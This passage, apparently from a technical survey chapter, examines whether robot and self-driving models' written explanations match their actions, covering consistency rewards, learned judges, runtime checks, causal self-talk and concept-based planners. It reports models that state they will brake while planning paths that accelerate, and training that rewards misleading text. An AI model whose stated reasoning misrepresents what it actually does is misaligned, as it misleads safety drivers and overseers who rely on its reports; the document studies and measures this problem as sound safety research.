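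Latent reasoning is a different way to deal with the time it takes to generate text. The model still carries out intermediate steps at run time, but as lists of numbers inside the network. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) replaces written reasoning with these steps, which take fewer tokens and less time. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that there are reasons besides speed to do this. A sentence such as "first finish subtask 1" covers many movements, so it gives little guidance about the next one, and words convey precise geometry poorly.

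Their model generates numerical thoughts that never become text, then uses them to produce a sequence of actions. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes objects, positions, instructions and goals, the model averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, an existing VLA. The largest gains came when objects had moved or the goal had changed. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show that numerical thoughts are better than written ones in an otherwise identical model.

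Wu, Matsushima and Ota describe their model's thoughts as "shareable" and "verifiable", but they mean that models can share and verify them. During training, a slowly updated copy of the network has to predict the right actions from the main network's thoughts. If it can, the thoughts contain information useful for choosing actions. A person still can't read them to find out that the robot has mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver.

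Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) try to keep some of this readability in *Fast-ThinkAct*. Their model learns compact latent reasoning from a teacher model, and this reasoning can be translated into words. It cuts delay by up to 89.3% compared with leading VLAs that write out their reasoning. But the action is based on the latent reasoning, and a fluent translation could still omit a number that affected the action or add a reason that played no part in it. A builder would therefore have to test the translation as well as the link between the latent reasoning and the action.

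## Making the explanation agree with the scene and the action

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) edited a cyclist into a photograph of a road and gave the picture to a driving model. The model wrote that the car should slow down, then planned a path on which it sped up. A second model, Alpamayo 1.5, wrote that it would yield, but planned a path on which the car steered without braking. A safety driver who read either text would expect the car to brake, and might wait too long before braking herself.

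The first model's reinforcement learning rewarded only how close its planned path was to the human driver's. Suppose the human driver braked, and the model produces two outputs whose paths brake equally well. One includes the sentence "I am braking," and the other includes "The road is clear." Both outputs earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first. If both beat the model's other attempts, training makes the false sentence more likely too, because it raises the probability of every token in a successful output, including the words. Such a reward discourages a false sentence only if the sentence makes the path worse. Some of the policies in the previous section act just as well without their text, so for them this kind of reward would hardly discourage false explanations.

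Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap, because its loss compares the text and the path with the recording but never with each other.

### Rewarding a match between text and path

*Alpamayo-R1*, the driving model trained on the Chain of Causation labels, adds this comparison through reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, and each output gets a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

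$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its supervised version. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

The reward has three parts. For the first, a large reasoning model uses the camera image and the labelled explanation to score the text from 0 to 5 on whether it gives the right decision and the right causes. The second scores the path, penalizing collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

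The third part is the consistency reward. A program converts the planned path into simple motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and searches the text for the stated behaviour. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. It is also 0 if the program can't find a recognised decision in the text, so the model can't earn the reward by being vague.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

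| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows a risk of training explanations by grading them. The explanations scored much higher with the grader but became a worse guide to what the car would do. Someone comparing the two versions by their explanations alone would probably have chosen the less consistent one.

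Adding the consistency reward raised the match to 0.85. It also brought the path closer to the human driver's, although neither of the two rewards in that row measures this distance. The reasoning reward probably brought the text closer to the human driver's decision, and the consistency reward brought the path closer to the text. In one example, the supervised model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in its planned path the car stopped partway and never moved off. After training with the consistency reward, the path included the whole sequence. *WorkDrive* (2026), which trains a model to drive through roadworks, rewards agreement between the declared manoeuvre and the curve of the planned path. It too reports better paths without a training term for distance from the human's path.

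A consistency of 0.85 still leaves a mismatch in about one output in seven. The rule also doesn't specify whether the text or the path should change. If a path wrongly accelerates towards a junction, the model can get the reward either by braking or by writing that the junction is clear. The rule doesn't check causes either, so "slowing for the red light" matches any path that slows, even if there is no light. Only the reasoning grade can detect this error. *Commit2Drive* (2026) surveys such methods and concludes that they encourage or measure consistency, while guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model.

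### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations improve when reinforcement learning improves its driving. They compared versions of an Alpamayo model from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. An annotator looked at the camera image and judged whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked separately which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

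The later version's steering improved most reliably in scenes where its explanation was also better. But it also improved in scenes where both versions' explanations were equally wrong, and in some where the annotator preferred the earlier explanation. When the two versions gave similar explanations, the later version's speed control improved about as much whether or not those explanations were grounded in the scene. The earlier version did better only where the two explanations differed and neither fitted the scene.

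Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair because their study divides just 200 scenes into six groups. Still, the study shows that builders can't treat better driving as a sign of better explanations.

### Five links from the image to the path

Their remedy is to check the whole explanation and not just the announced manoeuvre. Their planner writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification for the move ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre chosen from a fixed list ($z_3$). It then outputs a path $a$ of 24 positions covering the next six seconds. If the text fully determined the path, each step would depend only on the one before it:

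$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3)$$

In such a policy, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would have to produce a right turn, because the image $o$ could affect the path only through the text. Their planner can also use the image directly when it plans the path. Changing the text and observing the result would show how much the text affects the path, but Foutter and colleagues consider this impractical to train on directly. They instead check whether neighbouring steps agree in meaning.

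If the camera shows a cyclist in the lane, the description should mention the cyclist, the justification should follow from the description, the manoeuvre should follow from the justification, and the path should carry out the manoeuvre. The fifth check compares the path directly with the justification. If the justification is that the car must brake hard, but the manoeuvre is the vaguer "speed adapt", a path on which the car barely slows could pass the fourth check but would fail the fifth.

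Checking five links for every output during training requires a fast automatic judge. The researchers collected 40,000 records from four sources of equal size:

- explanations that the language model Gemini had written for recorded human driving;
- the planner's own outputs before reinforcement learning;
- records in which one part, such as the scene description, came from a different record;
- records in which Gemini had deliberately introduced one subtle contradiction.

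Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each link in each record as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead map of the path and a chart of the car's speed. The researchers used these labels to train a smaller vision-language model, Pinocchio, to make the same judgements.

Four people judged 100 records to check Gemini's labels. The table shows how often Gemini agreed with their majority judgment, and how well Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels on 250 new examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent links and on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

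| Link | Gemini agrees with human majority | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Image to scene description | 87% | 0.81 |
| Scene to justification | 87% | 0.78 |
| Justification to manoeuvre | 95% | 0.94 |
| Manoeuvre to path | 88% | 0.88 |
| Justification to path | 88% | 0.90 |

These agreement rates leave out the 5 to 10 records per link on which the four annotators split evenly, which were presumably the hardest. On a scale that corrects for chance, Gemini agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, except on the second link, where it scored 0.39 and they scored 0.53. The definition of that link is also unclear, because the main account compares the justification with the scene description, but Gemini was instructed to compare it with the camera image. Nobody tested Pinocchio directly against human judgements, so its accuracy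 measures how well it reproduces Gemini's judgements.

### Pinocchio as a reward

During reinforcement learning, each output earned the sum of three terms:

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e(\text{consistent}) + r_{\text{format}}$$

ADE, the average displacement error, is the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. $P_e$ is the probability Pinocchio assigns to link $e$ being consistent. The last term is 1 if the output has the required parts and −10 if it doesn't.

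The logarithm heavily penalizes a single bad link. If Pinocchio gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the output loses 0.53 points. If it gives four links 0.99 and the fifth 0.01, the output loses 4.65 points. The planner therefore can't use a good scene description to make up for a path that contradicts its justification.

The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared this reward with several others, including one that uses only the distance from the human path. Another uses a general vision-language model to judge the planner's output against a reference explanation and path, much as Alpamayo-R1's reasoning reward does. An output counts as consistent overall only if all five links pass.

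| Training | ADE | Consistent overall | Scene description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Distance reward | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Judge reward | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Distance, Pinocchio and format | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The distance reward raised overall consistency by about 16 points. Most of this gain seems to have come from better paths. The path matched the justification far more often, while the scene descriptions hardly improved. A planner that brakes when it should will more often match a text that calls for braking, even if the text is no better.

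The Pinocchio reward gave the highest overall consistency, but about 4% more trajectory error than the distance reward. Its lead over the judge reward was only 3.9 points, and 2.4 points on American scenes. The judge reward did better on scene descriptions. The judge could compare them with a reference, while Pinocchio had to check them against the image, which is one of the tasks it does worst.

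Gemini also graded these results. It had already written the explanations for supervised training and labelled the data for Pinocchio, so the planner was trained to satisfy a model that imitates its grader. If Gemini tends to accept confident descriptions of objects that aren't there, Pinocchio may have learned to accept them too, and the planner may have learned to write them. This alone could account for the lead of a few points over the judge reward. The 18-point lead over the distance reward is harder to explain this way, particularly since the judge reward produced nearly as large a gain without using Gemini's consistency labels.

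Foutter and colleagues also tried rewarding texts that raised the planner's confidence in its own path. Overall consistency fell to 25.0%, lower than before reinforcement learning. A text can raise this confidence without describing the path in ordinary language. For example, if "the lane is clear" always came before braking, it would predict braking perfectly but mislead readers.

Even the best planner broke at least one link in almost four outputs out of ten.

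### Sixty-six inserted hazards

The cyclist example at the start of this section came from another test, on situations that rarely occur in training data. The researchers picked 66 German scenes at random and used Gemini to edit one hazard into each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Each model planned a path for both the original and the edited picture. Gemini then compared the two outputs and scored the change in the text, the change in the path, and whether both changes fitted the hazard and each other, with only full marks counting as a success.

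| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both respond and agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Judge reward | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Distance reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In the last column, the Pinocchio planner succeeds in five scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. With so few successes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 17% for the Pinocchio planner and 2% to 13% for Alpamayo 1.5, so the test doesn't establish which is better. The path responded in 21 scenes for the Pinocchio planner and 10 for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference less likely to be chance. But Alpamayo 1.5 is a different model with different training, so the difference can't be attributed to the consistency reward.

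The test is better evidence that all four models did poorly. Even at the top of its interval, the best model would respond properly in both text and path in only about one scene in six. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, which may have lowered every score. The researchers advise treating the figures as a rough signal.

The table also shows that the car sometimes acts better than it explains. The Pinocchio planner's path responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the path reacted to a hazard that the text failed to identify properly. A passenger in such a car would feel it brake and read a different reason for it, or none.

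### Choosing the action that fits the plan

A builder can also enforce agreement while the agent is running, without retraining it. Wu and colleagues, who described the arm that planned to pick up the soup and grasped the cream cheese, developed a method for this called SEAL. It works in three stages:

1. The policy writes its plan for the next step, then generates ten candidate sequences of actions for that plan.
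2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the plan, an image from the start of the episode and an image of the predicted result. It decides whether the result fulfils the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The method depends on the policy sometimes producing a sequence that fulfills the plan. If each sequence independently has a 30% chance of doing so, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time. If the policy never reaches for the soup, sampling ten sequences doesn't help.

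On simulated tasks like those in its training data, the robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time with SEAL. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, SEAL raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods. In the hardest test, which changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, SEAL succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points above the next-best method.

With SEAL, the stated plan affects what the robot does. If the plan named the cheese instead of the soup, GPT-4o would accept different sequences. An intent caption taken from the plan therefore better predicts the robot's next move. GPT-4o's check doesn't cover reasons, because the plans list steps but give no reasons for them. It also enforces a mistaken plan as strictly as a good one.

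The results come from simulation, where a copy of the simulator can predict outcomes almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in that model would cause the checks to miss some mismatches. Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, and that the checks add delay.

For cars, even comparing the explanation with the action is difficult. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that a driving model's text refers to things in the scene, as in "stop behind the van", while its path is a list of coordinates. The monitor it proposes must locate the van before it can check whether the path stops behind it.

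### Correcting the text before it is finished

SEAL keeps the text unchanged and selects an action to fit it. TRUST, the system in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026), instead corrects the text while the model is writing it, and the model then acts on the corrected version.

TRUST is a separate network that takes the camera images and the text so far as input and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. To train it for driving, the researchers sampled six explanations per scene from Alpamayo 1.5 and kept the scenes in which the explanations contradicted each other. A vision-language model then labelled each explanation, counting it as correct only if its claims matched the images and it proposed appropriate behaviour. TRUST learned to predict these labels from any point in the text.

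When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST steers the next word. It takes the ten tokens that the driving model considers most likely and changes their probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w) \propto \pi(w)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(g(w) - \bar{g})\big)$$

Here $\pi(w)$ is the driving model's own probability for token $w$, $g(w)$ is TRUST's estimate, in log-odds, that the text will be correct if it continues with $w$, and $\bar{g}$ is the average of these estimates. The strength $\beta$ was 15 for driving. If the only candidates were "accelerate" at 80% and "stop" at 20%, and TRUST's estimate were 0.2 higher for "stop", the probability of "stop" would rise to 83%.

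TRUST's warnings matched the judge's verdict on 88.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations. Steering raised the share of correct explanations from 75.9% to 90.0%. Generating four complete explanations and keeping the one TRUST rated highest, which takes about as long as steering, raised it to 85.9%. With a different judge and a sample of 100 scenes, the improvement was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

The researchers then let the model drive in a simulator on 888 clips. They report the clearest safety benefit on the 300 hardest, where collisions fell from 15.33% of clips to 10.67% (46 to 32). Over all 888 clips, they fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant. These figures imply that collisions on the other 588 clips rose from about 98 to 104. That rise may well be chance, but it means the benefit is established only for the hard clips.

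The choice of hard clips also calls for some caution, because they were the ones on which the unsteered model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Part of that error is due to chance, so a second attempt would tend to stay closer to the path even without steering. This matters less for collisions, because the unsteered model collided about as often on the hard clips as on the rest. Choosing the best of four explanations, tested on the same 300 clips, did not reduce collisions.

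Steering DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, made its text more accurate but did not improve its behaviour. The accuracy of its claims about whether the gripper was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and that of its claims about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Over 1,509 attempts, task success went from 78.86% to 78.26%, as steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

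This may be because the robot's actions depended little on its text. When the unsteered model's text described an upcoming grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely at all in the rest. In another test, with 100 attempts per condition, replacing the robot's text with gibberish or removing it did not worsen the robot's performance. Correcting this model's text made it a better description of what the robot should do, so a supervisor who noticed the improvement could easily have expected better behaviour.

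The driving model evidently responds to its text to some extent, since TRUST changed only the text. But in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), inserting reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration left Alpamayo 1.5's paths nearly unchanged. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that a stated left or right turn does not reliably predict the planned path. Perhaps a correction that agrees with the camera image can change a close decision, while a reason that contradicts the image has no effect.

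TRUST adds about 81% to the time Alpamayo 1.5 takes, which comes to 2.3 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 30 metres in that time, so the method is far from ready for the road.

### Consistent and still unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues concede that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A model can write a text that passes all five checks and still compute its path without using that text. The robot arm that always takes the leftmost object would pass the checks whenever that object is a glass near the edge of the table, and a consistency reward would reinforce its output.

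Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but they assume that a faithful policy's steps agree in meaning as well as in cause. A policy that always accelerated because it had written "slow down" would break that assumption, since its text would control the path but contradict it. A robot arm that mistook an empty glass for a full one would fail the check against the image even if it gave its real reason. A failed check is still worth fixing because the text would mislead a reader, but the agent may have misperceived the scene rather than misreported its reasons.

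## Building the decision so that it depends on the explanation

The planners in the previous section could produce a path without using their own text because the part of the network that produced the path also received the camera image. Some designs limit or remove that direct image input. The agent computes its explanation first and then chooses its action from the explanation, so changing the explanation should change the action.

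### An agent that takes its own reports as input

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, a DeepMind paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, set five requirements for any method of producing explanations:

- Grounded: the explanation uses terms that people outside the system understand. (This is not grounding in the earlier sense of being true of the scene.)
- Flexible: the method can produce explanations in many forms, such as categories or sentences.
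- Minimally interfering: it hardly affects how the agent trains or performs.
- Scalable: it is easy to apply to a network of any size.
- Faithful: it describes the system accurately, ideally in a way that researchers can check by intervening.

They argue that existing methods usually fail at least one of these. A decoder, a network trained to translate an agent's internal state into readable terms, meets the first four but isn't faithful, because it can show that the agent's memory contains some information but not that the agent uses it. Building readable terms into the agent's own computation makes them faithful, but it restricts the agent and often lowers its performance.

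Roy and colleagues looked for a compromise using a simulated 3D space with five rooms. Each trial starts with the agent in the middle room and one duck in each of the four outer rooms. Each duck is tagged with a nonsense word, which the agent can read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and earns a reward for touching the right duck. The tags stay where they are between trials, except for a 10% chance that they are shuffled. To do well, the agent has to remember which tag is where.

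At each step the agent outputs a message, $z_t$, estimating which room each tag is in. Training compares these messages with the tags' actual rooms. Since the agent can't know the location of a tag it hasn't seen, it does best by spreading its probability over the possible rooms.

The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. Correlational faithfulness is how well the agent's next move fits its message. To measure causal faithfulness, they replaced the agent's message with one naming a different room and recorded how often the agent went there. An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful, because its output doesn't affect the agent's action.

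Feeding the message back to the agent along with its next observation barely helped. The agent's memory already contains the information in the message, so training gives the agent no reason to use the message.

Causal Self-Talk (CST) makes the agent forget. During training, it replaces the agent's current memory with an earlier one, $m_{t'}$, and then updates that memory using the current message and the next observation, $x_{t+1}$:

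$$m'_{t+1} = f_\theta([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_{t'}), \qquad t' < t$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network that updates the memory. In the experiments, the memory always went back to its state at the start of the episode, when the agent had not seen any ducks. Only the message then contained what the agent had learned about them. Roy and colleagues tried three ways to train the agent to use it:

- In CST-RL, the agent continues in the simulator with the old memory and learns by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can. The memory loss has a 3% chance of happening at each step.
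- In CST-MR (memory reconstruction), the network has to rebuild the memory it would have had. The loss is the squared difference between the two memories, $\lVert m'_{t+1} - m_{t+1} \rVert^2$.
- In CST-PD (policy distillation), the agent with the old memory has to act like the agent with the full memory. The loss measures how far apart their action probabilities are over the following steps.

The last two methods can use recordings of earlier episodes, so they need no extra time in the simulator.

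All three methods made the agent much more causally faithful than the re-routed decoder, while correlational faithfulness stayed about the same. A builder who checked only whether the messages matched the agent's behaviour would have missed the difference.

The researchers also trained agents to write each message as a sentence about one tag, such as "The dax is in the red room." CST-RL again produced the largest effect and CST-PD a moderate one, while CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or had no effect. Faithfulness was weaker overall than with the first format, possibly because each message covered only one tag instead of all four.

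In a final test, the researchers shuffled the tags before every trial and gave the agent a message with the correct locations. Agents trained with CST could use this information to earn more reward, so a person can also use the message to steer the agent.

The interventions don't show that the agent relies on its messages in normal operation. To make an inserted message effective, the researchers also had to reset the agent's memory. Normally the memory is intact and contains the same information as the message, so the agent may be acting on its memory instead. Resetting the memory completely also means that the message has to contain everything relevant to the decision, which Roy and colleagues consider unrealistic in more complex environments.

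They also caution that CST-RL may have done well because of the task. The agent finds ducks fastest when its messages are accurate, so the reward favours faithful messages. In a task where false messages led to better actions, the same training could favour false messages. The messages also cover only the agent's beliefs about the world, not its goals, its plans or a comparison of its options.

### A planner that chooses by concepts

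In the main form of the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, the decision cannot bypass the explanation. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced CW-Net, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper on 2 September 2026.

CW-Net modifies an existing planner, which had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. The planner doesn't work directly from camera images. A separate perception system gives it a list-like description of the road, including the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then works in four steps:

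1. A scene encoder turns the description into a list of numbers, $h$.
2. A trajectory generator proposes several paths, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$.
3. A second encoder, $E$, combines the scene with each path.
4. A reward layer, $R$, scores each combination by how closely the path resembles human driving.

The car takes the path with the highest score. CW-Net removes the reward layer and puts two new layers in its place. The first, $C$, is a classifier that scores a set of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, $R'$, is a new reward layer that receives only the concept scores:

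$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau_i} R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big)$$

The researchers froze the rest of the network and trained only the classifier, on driving scenes labelled by type, and the new reward layer, to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulated driving on nuPlan, a large public benchmark, the modified planner's results were within 1% of the original's on every measure. This partly answers Roy and colleagues' concern about performance, since the researchers added readable terms without retraining the whole planner or making it drive much worse.

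The equation also shows that the reward layer can prefer one path to another only if their concept scores differ, because those scores are its only input. The concept names obscure this, since a concept such as a stopped vehicle ahead describes the scene, which is the same for all the candidate paths.

In this invented example, the reward layer multiplies the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" by 2 and subtracts the score for "close to another vehicle".

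| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Continue | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The car stops, and the driver sees "approaching stopped vehicle, 60%". That score helped determine the choice, but the path that continues scored 55% on the same concept. A five-point difference on each concept decided the choice, and the driver can't see it because the display shows only the chosen path's scores. The builder could make the explanation contrastive by also showing the scores for the next-best path. These small differences could also carry information about the paths that has little to do with the concepts' names.

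### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a real self-driving car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, and a dashboard screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept scores as percentages. The researchers describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood the car.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car set off. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone, so the test doesn't fully rule out the driver's explanation. Across the tests, however, the score tracked the car's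 speed and predicted when it would stop and start in this situation.

Kenny and colleagues ran this test on a variant of their architecture. If that variant let the planner choose a path without relying on the concept scores, the score could have predicted the stops without causing them.

In another place, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone and drove the route again. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept score and speed followed almost the same course. The difference between the curves with and without the cone measured 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of over 200 for random events.

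Removing the cone showed that the driver's explanation was wrong. It did not show that the stopped-vehicle concept caused the braking, since some other feature of the place could have both activated the concept and caused the braking. The evidence that the concept caused the braking comes from the architecture, in which the planner can choose a path only through its concepts. A more direct test would be to set the concept's score to zero and see whether the planner still chose to stop.

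In the last situation, the researchers told the driver to approach a cyclist and switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, which would normally reassure a driver, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

The caution was justified because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, even though the perception system had detected the person. A separate, rule-based safety system had overruled the planner and stopped the car. Without the concept score, the driver could have kept trusting the planner because of stops that the safety system made.

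These cases illustrate well what the scores can reveal, but they can't show how often the scores help. Kenny and colleagues selected situations in which the explanations proved useful, and they don't count how often a score might have misled the driver. The planner was also unusually likely to produce such surprises. Tomov (2026), a Motional researcher, describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps" in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the company's own account of the project.

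### Whether the explanations corrected people's ideas

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and the control group saw generic explanations meant to keep mental effort similar. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken initial belief, such as the belief that the cone had made the car brake.

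The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group. This difference of 1.58 standard deviations is very large for a study of this kind and statistically significant (p < 0.001). Ratings also varied more in the CW-Net group (standard deviation 1.63, compared with 0.89), so the explanations apparently persuaded some people much more than others.

The result shows that the explanations led people to doubt a particular mistake. Someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle will be less inclined to blame the cone. That doesn't mean they could predict what the car would do at the next junction. Every situation came from a case in which the driver was wrong, so the study didn't test whether the explanations would also make people abandon a correct idea.

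The version in *Nature* includes tests of how well people predict the car's behaviour. MIT News reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved these predictions in online studies based on driving in Las Vegas. *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, from the technology newsletter The Rundown, says that one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another analysed responses from 99 participants and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. Speed and steering already help people predict a car's next move, so this comparison is more demanding than one with a generic explanation. The concepts also helped during surprising events. The Rundown notes that a person drove the car during the public-road recordings, and that nobody has established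 whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

### What a concept means when it is often wrong

On scenes held back from training, the preprint's concept classifier detected an average of 77% of the real cases of a concept (recall), and an average of 23% of its detections of a concept were correct (precision).

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 scenes involve approaching a stopped vehicle. With 77% recall and 23% precision, the classifier would correctly detect 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. A driver who saw "approaching stopped vehicle" and looked for the vehicle would usually not find one. The recall and precision figures are averages, so a particular concept may do better or worse, and some apparent false alarms may be correct detections missing from the dataset's labels. MIT News says the large training set makes the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with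 the preprint's figures. The Rundown reports that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results also show classification errors.

An explanation can be faithful to the planner's choice without being grounded in the scene. The planner stopped beside the cone because its score for "approaching stopped vehicle" was high, although there was no vehicle. Kenny and colleagues interpret the score as a match between the current situation and training scenes with that label, so a better wording for a driver might be "the planner is treating this as a stopped-vehicle scene". The score is useful for predicting braking even when it describes the road wrongly. Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 50%.

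Frequent false alarms may also mean that a concept has the wrong name. A concept that is active in 335 scenes, only 77 of which contain a stopped vehicle, may detect something broader, such as any narrow gap or any reason to slow down. The score would still determine the car's choice, but the name would mislead people about when to expect that choice. A builder can check this by examining the false alarms. If most show narrow gaps, either the name should change or the classifier needs more training examples of narrow gaps without stopped vehicles.

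The cyclist case shows the opposite risk. A low score for "close to cyclist" could mean there is no cyclist, the classifier missed one, or the planner can't take cyclists into account at all. The driver could rule out only the first by looking at the road. Slowing down was sensible in either of the other cases, but the driver couldn't tell which it was from the score alone.

### What the builder gives up

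CW-Net uses concept scores to choose the path, and those scores are also its explanation. The planner therefore can't bypass its explanation, which is possible when a model writes free-text reasoning before an action. CW-Net also doesn't need to generate long text.

The drawback is a fixed vocabulary. The builder has to choose the concepts in advance and find labelled scenes for each one. A model that writes freely could mention a fire on the road even if nobody had planned for fires, but CW-Net can't name a fire unless it has a concept for it. The fire may still affect the encoders, and any effect on the choice has to pass through the existing concepts, so the car might stop for the fire while the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle". A faithfulness test would not reveal the problem, because the planner really did choose through that concept.

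CW-Net also can't explain why it detected a concept. In the cone case, the driver could learn that the planner was treating the place as a stopped-vehicle scene, but not which feature of the place had caused the mistake. In the cyclist case, the researchers found that the planner lacked suitable inputs, and they suggest it may also have had too few training scenes with cyclists or an ineffective training loss. These faults need different repairs, but the concept score looks the same for all of them. PW-Net, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, compared the current situation with specific examples, which an engineer could inspect for the feature that caused the match. Kenny and colleagues propose combining the two approaches.

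Finally, the concepts explain only the planner's choice, which other parts of the car can override. When the car stopped for the cyclist, the planner had chosen a path that did not stop, so CW-Net's explanation was faithful to a decision that the car did not carry out. The driver noticed that something was wrong, but only later analysis showed that the backup system had braked. If the display had shown when that system took control, the driver would have known immediately.

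## Scoring what an explanation says

A builder with thousands of explanations can't have people read them all after every change to the model. People's ratings also tend to measure how convincing a text is, as they did for the Frogger rationales. Builders therefore score each explanation automatically, either by comparing it with one a person wrote for the same scene or by having a language model grade it.

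### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "turn left because the path ahead is blocked by a chair", and the agent outputs the same sentence with "table" in place of "chair". Ten of the eleven words match, even though the agent's reason is false.

BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference. Its usual form takes the geometric mean of the precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, and lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. For the sentence about the table, it gives

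$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. The output "go left, since a chair is in the way" gives the true reason, but it has no run of three words in common with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0.

METEOR combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. Both are 10/11 here, so the basic form of METEOR gives about 0.91. CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that are common across the whole set of references. A mistake in a rare word therefore lowers the score more than one in a stock phrase, but replacing "chair" with the harmless "seat" could lower it about as much as replacing it with "table".

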